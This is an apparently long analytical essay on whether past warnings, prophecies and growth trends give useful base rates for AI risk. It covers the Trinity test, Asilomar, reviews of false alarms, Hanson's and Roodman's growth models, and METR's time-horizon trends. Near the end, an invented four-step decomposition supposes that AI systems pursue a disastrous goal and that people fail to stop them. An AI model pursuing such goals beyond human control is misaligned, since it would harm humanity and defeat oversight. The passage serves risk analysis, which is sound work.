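In the summer of 1942, a group of American physicists led by Robert Oppenheimer studied the idea of a hydrogen bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, noticed that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything there had ever been on Earth. The heat might fuse nitrogen in the air or hydrogen in the oceans, which might release enough energy to spread the reaction around the world. Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of this.

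The group immediately did more calculations, which convinced Teller and the others that the reaction could not sustain itself. The reaction had looked possible only because Teller had made very pessimistic assumptions. The first test, in July 1945, did not ignite the atmosphere.

A Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski and colleagues set out the physics. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* notes that they thought it unreasonable to expect a runaway reaction but gave no probability for one. Compton reportedly told an interviewer that he would have stopped the tests if the risk had been above three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. The same paper doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number.

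Ord praises the physicists for checking, but not the conditions in which they did it. Secrecy ruled out any outside review, and the physicists wanted their country to have the bomb. He also points to a later mistake in a similar calculation. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test expected an explosion of 5 megatons, but it was three times as large because they had assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing.

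The possibility of such errors can matter more than the calculated risk. As an invented example, suppose a calculation puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000,000, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake and the risk is really 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 1 in 91,000. This is about 11 times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake.

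Teller's worry would not have appeared on a list of public alarms at the time, since hardly anyone outside the project knew of it. Scientists may settle many such worries among themselves. If so, the warnings that reach the public may be better founded than the average worry, because experts have already discarded the weakest ones, or they may just make better stories.

### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

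In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to do this with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, using *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists worried that an altered strain could escape from the laboratory and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

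In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments until they understood the risks better. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met the following February at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under safety measures that matched the estimated danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal rules in 1976.

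No epidemic followed, though the precautions might have prevented one. The authorities relaxed the rules from the late 1970s onwards, as experiments suggested that the danger was small, and laboratories have since used the technique on an enormous scale without causing the feared outbreak. This suggests that the early fears were exaggerated, at least for ordinary experiments. It is much weaker evidence about experiments that deliberately make a germ more dangerous.

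### A review of 88 alleged false alarms

These three cases are famous, which makes them a poor sample. The closest thing to a systematic count comes from a European Environment Agency project on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a suspected danger before they have proof. The first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) covered only dangers that people had ignored despite warnings. Its editors had asked industry for examples of unnecessary precautions but received none they considered suitable.

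Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap in the second volume (2013) with *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They compared each case with reviews by scientific bodies and counted it as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the suspected risk and later evidence had shown with at least 67% confidence that the risk did not exist.

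| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Hair dyes and cancer |
| Reducing the risk could create another one | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

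The swine flu case shows how a well-informed warning can fail. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died. Their virus resembled the one behind the pandemic of 1918–1919, which had killed at least 40 million people. Previous new strains had led to epidemics, and two theories about the timing of flu outbreaks also suggested that an epidemic was due. President Ford's experts voted unanimously to vaccinate everyone in the country. The epidemic never came, and officials suspended the programme over reports of a rare nerve disease after about 40 million people had received the vaccine.

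The other three false alarms were about a corn disease, the safety of irradiated food and the sweetener saccharin. Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, and regulators could not have known then that the mechanism does not seem to occur in people.

#### How the scoring changes the result

Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are rare. Their own categories also allow other conclusions:

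| What counts as a false alarm | False alarms | Cases compared | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four they identified, among all cases | 4 | 88 | 5% |
| The same four, compared only with real risks | 4 | 32 | 13% |
| The four and all unregulated alarms | 15 | 43 | 35% |
| The four, all unregulated alarms and all undecided cases | 47 | 75 | 63% |

The third row is probably closer than the first to what most people mean by a false alarm. Large studies found no link between the vaccine and autism, and this alarm was left out of the count only because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. But the third row is an imperfect match, since some unregulated alarms were justified, such as the one about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many users.

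The last row goes too far, because "undecided" does not mean "safe". Even so, the standard of proof favours the people who gave the warning. When scientific bodies disagreed, Hansen and Tickner usually declined to call the alarm false. They note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category for things that probably don't cause cancer. If graders demand evidence that strong, many false alarms will stay undecided for ever.

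In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) made a related objection to *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), an earlier version of the review. He argued that Hansen and colleagues had called many uncertain risks real without evidence of harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately high estimates as true values and uncertain statistical associations as causes. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but stand by the main result.

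The selection of cases is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a base rate. Hansen and Tickner's list includes only cases that a critic had called a false alarm, and most of them came from a few books. It omits warnings so plainly correct that nobody attacked them, as well as alarms that people quickly forgot. Hansen and Tickner also say that false alarms are rare compared with ignored dangers, but they are comparing their list with a volume whose editors had looked specifically for ignored dangers.

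#### Mazur's 31 warnings

The sociologist Allan Mazur started from a better list, the cases in Edward Lawless's 1977 book on public controversies about technology. Mazur graded 31 warnings from the book using later evidence. Because Lawless had chosen the cases decades earlier, Mazur could not pick them by how they had turned out. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, reports that 18 of the 31 warnings (58%) were valid.

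Mazur also looked for signs that could have distinguished valid warnings from the others at the time. Warnings were more often valid when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from officials or campaigners, and also when the news wasn't already full of other health scares. The amount of publicity made no difference. Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT was an exception to both signs, since she was not a research scientist and wrote when people were already worried about other chemicals.

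Mazur's grades are also open to dispute. Hansen and Tickner cite him for the claim that mercury in fish was a false alarm, but they classify the mercury as a real risk.

### Ehrlich's famine and a list of 26 failures

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. He argued that population was growing faster than the food supply. Famines killed many people in that decade, including in Bangladesh and Cambodia, but the toll was a small fraction of what he had predicted. World population has more than doubled since 1968, and food production has grown faster than population.

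Ehrlich's forecast cannot be defended by arguing that the warning prevented the disaster, as defenders of such forecasts sometimes do, because he wrote that the famines would come despite any emergency programme begun at that point. Farmers in India and Pakistan had also begun planting the new high-yield wheat before his book appeared. Ehrlich was a scientist with a plausible mechanism, but he studied butterflies, and the forecast depended on how quickly farming could improve.

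*The Global Warming Alarm* (Green, 2011) reported an even worse count for the experts. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who both study forecasting, collected 71 possible comparisons with warnings about climate change. They kept 26 in which experts, politicians and the media had endorsed a forecast of human catastrophe from environmental damage and people had called for strong action. According to Green, none of the 26 forecasts was accurate, and governments acted in 23 cases and did harm in 20. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2013) names the 1960s famine alarm as one of the 26.

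The statistician Andrew Gelman liked the method but not how Green and Armstrong had applied it. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, Gelman (2013) checked the two cases he knew best. Green and Armstrong had given the warning about radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, a score of −1, which should mean that the effect went in the opposite direction. But radon is thought to cause several thousand cancers a year in the United States, and Hansen and Tickner list it as a real risk. Green and Armstrong also gave a −1 to the warning that power lines cause cancer, although Gelman thought the consensus was that power lines have no effect, which should be scored 0.

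Hansen and Tickner, who favour precaution, found that 5% of their cases were false alarms. Green and Armstrong, who were sceptical of warnings about climate change, found that 100% of theirs were. Their lists of cases differ, but the radon case shows that graders with opposite views can reach opposite verdicts on the same warning.

Gelman also objected that radon and power lines could harm only a limited number of people, whereas a changing climate could flood whole countries. He still thought small risks could teach us something about large ones if the analysis allowed for the difference in scale. That difference matters for AI too, because Mazur's 58% is the share of warnings in which a technology turned out to harm people's health, and none of his valid warnings led to the end of civilisation. Someone could reasonably use the figure to argue that AI is probably dangerous in some way, but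 it isn't an estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone.

### Warnings that prevent their own confirmation

Suppose that experts issue 100 warnings, of which 50 describe real dangers. If people take precautions every time and prevent 40 of the 50 disasters, only ten will happen. A sceptic who counts only the disasters that happened will conclude that 10% of the warnings were correct, although half were. Someone who credits precautions whenever no disaster follows will put the figure at 100%. Estimating the true rate requires evidence of what would have happened without the precautions.

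Some of that evidence exists for the year 2000 bug. Many computers stored only the last two digits of the year, so programmers warned that machines would confuse 2000 with 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. Sceptics point out that countries that prepared less also had few problems. Others reply that those countries relied less on old computers and benefited from software repaired elsewhere.

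Engineers could test for the Y2K fault in advance by setting a computer's clock to just before midnight on December 31, 1999, and watching what happened. Such tests found real faults, so the programmers were right about the mechanism. But the tests can't show whether the faults would have caused the collapse that some people predicted, because that depended on how many systems would have failed together and how quickly people could have repaired them.

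The ozone case is easier to score. The warning counts as correct, even though the worst never happened, because some of the harm occurred before governments agreed on limits. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. Governments agreed to limit the gases two years later, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

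#### Risks that stay open

Scientists have warned about nuclear war since 1945, and nobody can yet mark the warning as right or wrong. About 80 years without one is some evidence, but how much depends on which estimates of the risk one wants to compare:

| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of 80 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 5% | 1.7% |

Eighty years without nuclear war is strong evidence against a risk of 5% a year. It is only weak evidence for a risk of 0.1% over 1%, because 80 such years are only about twice as probable at the lower rate. A risk of 1% a year adds up to a 63% chance of nuclear war within a century, so it is too early to cite nuclear war as a failed prediction.

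The consequences of a nuclear war are uncertain too. Burning cities could put enough soot into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet and ruin harvests. Ord thinks this might lead to human extinction, but says nobody knows how severe the cooling would be or how long it would last. If most people survived a nuclear war, the warning of war would have come true but not the warning of extinction.

### The argument from coffee

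Most people who use past warnings in an argument about AI mention a single warning instead of counting them. In a 2024 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander responded to someone who had implied that AI will be fine because people once worried about coffee and it turned out to be fine.

Alexander considers two broader arguments that the coffee example might stand for and finds problems with both. The first is that new technologies rarely go wrong, but people argue in the same way from overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. The second is that the world never ends, but people who warned about overpopulation expected many deaths rather than everyone's, and events such as the Black Death and AIDS have killed enormous numbers of people. Neither argument explains why coffee is relevant. He adds that even the coffee example may be wrong, because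 kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and people who met in them did contribute to revolutions in England and France.

Alexander then noticed that his own side uses the same kind of argument. The AI researcher Stuart Russell often tells the story of Rutherford and Szilárd to warn against being too sure that superhuman AI is impossible. Alexander had found this persuasive, but the story shows only that experts were once wrong to call something impossible. Experts have also called perpetual motion impossible, and they were right. At most, the story refutes a claim of 100% certainty, which few people make.

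An example tells us even less if the speaker went looking for it. Suppose we want to know whether 50% or 90% of alarms are false. A person who searches for a false alarm will find one in either case, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. If we instead draw one alarm at random and it is false, the ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 in favour of the higher rate. If nine out of ten random alarms are false, the ratio is about 40. The coffee and Rutherford examples were not chosen at random.

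The speaker may hope that one example will remind listeners of many others, such as the panic over violent video games. Alexander replies that listeners could as easily remember dangers that people took too lightly, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. Anyone who wants to justify a general rule that alarms are usually false would have to show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers. He thinks nobody has shown this and that it may be impossible to show, but he admits that requiring such proof would rule out more than 90% of public debate.

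This is slightly too pessimistic, since Mazur's 31 cases are a small attempt at such a count. Among neglected dangers, the count should include only those that experts warned about, such as leaded petrol, which governments allowed despite warnings from public health experts in the 1920s. A danger that nobody foresaw shows that a lack of warnings doesn't guarantee safety, but it doesn't help us judge how far to trust a warning.

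### "The Doomers Were Right"

The 2025 essay *The Doomers Were Right* took the opposite side from the coffee argument. It argued that many people who warned that an innovation would ruin a valued part of life had been correct by their own standards. People no longer recite poetry or sing together as they once did, and children seldom roam alone. The people who gave the warnings would have minded these losses, though modern readers may not.

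One reader objected that the cases were hand-picked and replied with a list of failed warnings, including predictions of the Rapture and the claim that the game *Dungeons & Dragons* would lead to Satanism. The reader argued that sceptics accept that new things sometimes do harm but think people tend to overestimate the threat, and that only an unbiased collection of cases could test this. Another reader defended the essay as a fair answer to the common impression that people who predict doom are always wrong. A few good examples can correct that impression but can't establish how often such people are right.

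Other readers questioned whether the cases were relevant to AI, since predicting that an invention will weaken a custom is a much smaller claim than predicting human extinction. Even the successful predictions may be less impressive than they seem, because if a custom was already declining, the invention people blamed may have been a product of the decline rather than its cause.

Lawless chose his cases before much of the evidence was in, which suggests a way to avoid hand-picking. Researchers could do the same for AI now by recording current warnings, including obscure ones, with their mechanisms and dates. Other people would grade them later under rules that everyone had accepted in advance.

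## Measured trends in growth, technology and AI

Measured trends require little of the grading that prophecies, forecasts and warnings need before they can count towards a base rate, because the record consists of numbers such as prices, output or test scores. The past cases are either earlier stretches of the same series or other series that people could have extended in the same way. To judge whether solar panels will keep getting cheaper, a forecaster can check how well earlier solar prices would have predicted later ones, or run the same check on fifty other products. The forecaster still has to choose what to measure, how many years to include and what kind of curve to fit.

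### Asteroid impacts

Extrapolation works best for asteroids. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* treats them as an exception among threats to human survival, because an impact is a purely physical event that scientists can model. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to end civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can work out how frequency falls as energy rises. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests.

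Suppose, using invented round numbers, that impacts of at least one kiloton happen four times a year, and that each tenfold increase in energy makes them eight times rarer. An impact a million times as powerful is six tenfold steps up, so it is 8^6 = 262,144 times rarer and happens about once in 66,000 years. If each step made impacts seven times rarer, it would happen once in 29,000 years, and if each step made them ten times rarer, once in 250,000 years. A small error in this factor compounds with every step, but thousands of observations keep the error small. Astronomers can also check the result by counting large asteroids through telescopes.

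There is no similar record of thousands of small AI takeovers for estimating how often a large one would happen. The essay adds that the main unknowns about AI concern technological progress and governance, which nobody knows how to model the way physicists model a falling rock.

### Hanson's growth modes

The longest series that people use in arguments about AI is the output of the world economy. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of this output going back two million years. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, divided history into "growth modes", periods in which output doubled at a roughly fixed interval. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article he wrote for general readers, gives these rounded figures:

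| Mode | Time for output to double | Doublings | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | 9 | – |
| Farming | 900 years | 7 | 250 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 10 so far | 60 times |

Hanson wrote that if another transition sped up growth by a similar factor, the economy would double in somewhere between a week and a month. He thought the most likely cause of such a transition was machines that could do most human mental work, because human labour earns most of the income in rich countries.

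The table doesn't quite produce that forecast, since dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives three weeks and three months. The forecast's shorter times fit the version of the model that Hanson preferred, in which industry has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years that the economy is still approaching. In that version, the industrial mode overtakes the farming mode in about 2020, when output should have been doubling roughly every 13 years. But output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, according to David Roodman, who built a rival model.

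Hanson's other version has an extra growth mode between farming and modern industry. It fits the data almost as well, but its recent increases in growth rate are smaller. If the next increase matches a past one, the next doubling time would be between about three weeks and four years, depending on which increase is repeated.

#### Are two transitions enough?

Two transitions are a very small sample for predicting a third. Someone in 1700 would have had only one, from foraging to farming. Using the same method, they would have expected the next mode to double every 3.6 years (900 divided by 250), but it actually doubled every 15. They would also have expected farming to last for nine doublings, as foraging had, which would have put the Industrial Revolution about 1,800 years too late.

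Hanson ran his own test using data up to 1900. The version with the extra mode predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and actual growth was 37-fold. His preferred version predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the transition to industry about 40 years too late. He concluded that timing estimates were less reliable than estimates of growth rates. The test covers only a transition already under way, so it provides little evidence about whether the model could predict a new one.

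The early data are also uncertain, because the foraging figures depend on a handful of population estimates. The foraging period may have been a tenth as long as Hanson assumed. Growth under farming would then have been about 28 times as fast as under foraging, rather than 250 times. Yudkowsky also objected that a pattern in past growth need not continue once its causes change.

In the May 2000 version of his paper, Hanson found it hard to escape the conclusion that a dramatic change was likely within a century. By December, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode might appear in that time.

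### Erdil's probability of a new growth mode

The forecaster Ege Erdil used Hanson's modes to estimate the probability of another transition. In his preferred model, each doubling of output carries the same unknown chance of ending the current mode. The data are 8.9 doublings for foraging, 7.5 for farming and at least 10 for industry, which hasn't ended. With a standard prior for an unknown rate, the probability that the industrial mode ends within the next x doublings is

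1 − (26.4 / (26.4 + x))².

Here 26.4 is the total number of doublings so far, and the exponent is 2 because two modes have ended. At one doubling every 20 years, the formula gives 14% for the next two doublings (40 years) and 29% for the next five (a century).

Hanson had suggested that a transition might be overdue, since the industrial mode had already lasted for more doublings than either earlier mode. In Erdil's model, a long industrial mode is evidence that transitions are rare, much as a run of failures lowers the estimated chance of success under the rule of succession. They used nearly the same numbers but disagreed about whether modes tend to last for a similar number of doublings.

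Erdil also tried a distribution that allows for much longer modes. It lowers the probabilities to about 5% for two doublings and 10% for five. He rejected it because it gives too much weight to modes lasting thousands of doublings, which are probably physically impossible. Two completed modes are too little data to tell which distribution is better.

Raising the 14% to an even chance takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 6, far less than the 10,000 that MacAskill's prior required. When Erdil wrote, in the early 2020s, he thought the evidence from AI fell well short of a ratio of 6. He estimated that if a transition happened within about a century, there was a 65% chance that AI would be the cause. Multiplying this by the 29% chance of such a transition gives about a 19% chance of an AI-driven transition in that time.

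### Roodman's accelerating economy

Hanson and Erdil treat the Industrial Revolution as a jump between periods of steady growth. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted one accelerating curve to the whole period from 10,000 BC to 2019. In its simplest form, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, y:

growth rate = s × y^B.

If B is zero, growth is exponential and the doubling time is constant. If B is positive, a larger economy grows faster, perhaps because more people have more ideas and everyone can use them. Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), estimates B at 0.55. At that value, each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes 68% as long as the last.

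Output took 19 years to double up to 2019, so the next three doublings would take 13, nine and six years. The infinite series of doublings would take only 41 years in total, so output would become infinite in about 2060. Roodman's full model, which includes random shocks and uses the whole data series, gives a median date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side.

Infinite output is impossible, and a similar forecast for population started to fail within a decade. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this kind of curve to 2,000 years of population estimates. It reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026, a date they seem to have chosen as a joke. But population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, as women in most of the world had fewer children.

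Roodman tested his model by fitting it only to the data before a given date and checking where the next observation fell in the predicted range. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, which supports Hanson's view that industry was a break with the past. All four observations since 1990 were unusually low. The 95% range around 2047 doesn't allow for the possibility that the equation itself is wrong.

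Roodman took the infinity as a sign of instability. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up to the model, output shot up and then collapsed. He thought AI was the most plausible cause of another economic explosion, but the model can't be used to predict whether that explosion would end in ruin.

*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a commentary by a colleague, offers a reason for the recent slowdown. If new ideas become harder to find, steady growth requires an ever larger population to look for them. Growth accelerates only if extra output also produces extra people, which it no longer does in rich countries. AI systems that could do research might restore this link, because companies can use their income to buy more computers to run them. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on what AI can do as well as on the historical curve.

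Growth may even be slower than exponential. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) presents strong evidence, across countries and periods, that productivity (how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital) rises by similar amounts rather than by similar percentages. The difference is small at first, but after a century a starting level of 100 reaches 724 if it grows by 2% a year and 300 if it grows by two points a year.

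### How well extrapolation has worked for technology

Records of single technologies cover less time than records of economic growth, but there are many more of them. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested extrapolation on 53 products, including transistors, solar panels and beer. For each product, they forecast costs from past dates by assuming that the average yearly change over the previous five years would continue, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They made 6,391 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead.

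To measure the error, they took the logarithm of the actual cost minus the logarithm of the forecast, so that a cost of twice the forecast counts as the same size of error as a cost of half the forecast. They divided this by the typical size of the product's yearly fluctuations, which allowed them to combine steady products with erratic ones. If the fluctuations are independent from year to year, the average squared error should be

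[(m − 1)/(m − 3)] × (τ + τ²/m),

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used. The first term in the second bracket comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from misjudging the slope, and eventually dominates because the forecast moves further from the true line every year. The square root gives the size of a typical error, in units of one year's usual fluctuation:

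| Years ahead | Using 5 past changes | Using 16 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

A ten-year forecast of solar panel costs based on 16 past changes would typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.9, compared with 3.2 for one based on five. The real errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a good or bad year tended to be followed by another of the same kind. Allowing for this, Farmer and Lafond estimated a chance of about 5% that solar panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

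Forecasts based on longer records did better, at least up to records of 16 changes, the longest for which there were enough data. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. Trends sometimes changed suddenly, but not often enough to make extrapolation useless.

However, Farmer and Lafond began with 66 products and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They judged this from the full cost record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The test therefore shows how well one can predict a technology that keeps improving, but leaves out the risk that a promising one stops improving.

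A second forecasting method may not provide an independent check on the first. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on how much of a product people had made. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods' errors were similar in size and direction.

### Trends in AI

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can do. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The tasks are mainly in software. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes.

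METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, and METR's table from the same month gives about 196 days since 2019. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a summary of the update, reports 131 days since 2023. Extending each trend for two years (730 days) from Claude Opus 4.5 gives very different results:

| Period used | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon in late 2027 |
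|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 13 times | 70 hours, or nearly two working weeks |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48 times | 250 hours, or about six working weeks |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 295 times | 1,570 hours, or about nine months of work |

All three forecasts come from the same measurements, but the longest is 22 times the shortest. This is another form of the reference class problem, because late 2027 can equally well be treated as a continuation of the past two years or of the past seven.

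Farmer and Lafond's results favour the longer period, because in their model a slope estimated from two years of data is nearly twice as uncertain as one from seven. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the update, notes that METR's first suggestion of a speed-up in 2024 relied on only six data points. But a longer record helps only if the underlying rate has stayed the same. The essay links the faster pace to companies devoting more of their computing power to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of that computing power and can no longer expand so quickly.

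Later results have favoured the faster trends. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The 196-day trend would have predicted about seven hours, and the 89-day trend about nine and a half. A METR employee calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the 2019–2025 trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. METR had already put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more by May. Two models are a small sample, though. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, with METR data up to April 2026, still gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023.

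#### Limits of the measurements

Some of the apparent speed-up comes from METR's choice of tasks. When METR added and removed tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for old models and higher estimates for new ones make the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the growth expected over two years from 104-fold to 295-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and notes that its new overall doubling time lies within the uncertainty range of the old one.

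METR made another correction in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Every horizon forecast in the table above is over 16 hours, so METR will need harder tasks to find out which forecast was right.

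The METR trend is also outside the range that Farmer and Lafond tested. Their fastest-improving product was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by more than half each year. Even in the slowest METR trend, the time horizon grows by a factor of 3.6 each year. The comparison is rough because task length and cost are different quantities. But Farmer and Lafond found that faster improvement usually came with larger fluctuations, which is a reason to allow for larger errors than their formula predicts.

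#### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) into one score. In Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-4 scores 125.8 and o1, a model from December 2024, scores 142.3. Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports a score of 167 for the model of that name. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, around 90% faster than the earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Two more years would take the best score to about 197 at the recent rate and about 183 at the earlier one. That 14-point difference is slightly smaller than the 16.5-point gap between GPT-4 and o1.

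The index supports METR's finding that progress has sped up since 2024. The evidence is only partly independent, since both organisations test many of the same models and companies may train their models to do well on similar tasks. A point on the index also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of useful work. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts that people can usefully forecast AI milestones, because these forecasts can be checked often enough to build up a track record. But it warns of a large gap between benchmarks and real-world effects, and argues that exam scores don't even allow us to predict whether AI will replace workers.

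### From capability to catastrophe

Trends in economic output bear more directly on claims that AI will transform the human world than on claims that AI will end it. If the economy began doubling every few weeks and kept doing so for a long time, almost anyone would say the human world had been transformed. Inferring extinction from such growth requires further assumptions. Hanson, who predicted extremely fast growth, thought robots that were well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate people.

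METR's trend is further from either outcome, because it measures success on test tasks. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone breaks one route to catastrophe into four steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

- AI systems can complete month-long software tasks by 2028 (70%).
- They can also carry out long projects outside tests (50%).
- Some of them pursue a goal that would be disastrous for humanity (20%).
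- People fail to stop them in time (30%).

Multiplying these gives 2.1%. If new measurements made the first step certain, the result would rise only to 3%. If evidence about how AI systems behave raised the third step from 20% to 60%, the result would rise to 6.3%. Faster progress could also affect the later steps, for instance by leaving people less time to notice a problem, but that would need a separate argument.

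## Reference class tennis and the rules proposed for ending it

Prophecies, technology forecasts, expert warnings and measured trends are all possible reference classes for claims about AI. They give very different probabilities for similar claims, so two people who disagree can each cite the one that supports their view, and neither can show that theirs is right. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010).

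Yudkowsky's example had three players. The pseudonymous blogger who said that beliefs in a coming new world had a 0% success rate expected nothing much to happen. Hanson compared AI with the start of farming and industry, and expected the whole world economy to speed up. Yudkowsky expected a single AI system to improve itself until it was far ahead of everyone else. He said that if he had to play, he would class this with the origin of life and the change from evolution to human design. Anyone who had expected things to go on roughly as before would have been badly wrong both times.

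Any of the players could later claim to have been right. If one AI system advances far faster than the others, people will compare it to the origin of life. If economic growth accelerates around the world, they will compare it to the start of farming. If nothing happens, they will compare the predictions to the failed prophecies based on the Book of Daniel. But a forecaster has to choose among these comparisons before knowing the outcome.

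Yudkowsky preferred to reason from causes and make only vague predictions, such as that some AI will eventually improve itself in this way. This avoids choosing a class, but a prediction without a date can never be proven wrong. One critic joked that Yudkowsky had found a way to win at reference class tennis by putting his topic in the class of things that people should think about in detail while ignoring similar cases.

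Yudkowsky accepted base rates for homework. Suppose a student planned to finish her last three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early, but finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early. If she plans to finish the next one 8 days early, it is sensible to expect her to finish it 1 day early and to ignore her reasons for thinking this time will be different. Yudkowsky compared this to drawing another ball from a barrel after seeing many balls from the same barrel. In his view, experiments on homework don't show that someone can ignore arguments about AI after looking at four jumps in growth.

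Hanson objected in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion. He said he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments, but he doubted that "intelligence" and "self-improving" were reliable concepts for forecasting, and wanted to see how well other people had done using those concepts. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson usually engaged with the arguments.

Yudkowsky also suggested writing down the past events without their labels to see how much they imply. Hanson's argument then becomes roughly that people began to grow crops and their numbers started doubling every 900 years, so a program that rewrites its own code will make the economy double every week or two. That sounds weak, but so does the unlabeled version of Yudkowsky's argument, which is that molecules began to copy themselves about four billion years ago, so a program that rewrites its own code will outpace the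 rest of the world.

### Harmless inventions and extinct ancestors

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a technology as important as AI, and that we should go ahead with it anyway. Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He considered whether Cowen might be relying on a low base rate, and showed how easily an opponent could produce a high one:

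- People have made about 100 major inventions since the start of farming, and none has killed humanity, so the rate is about 0%.
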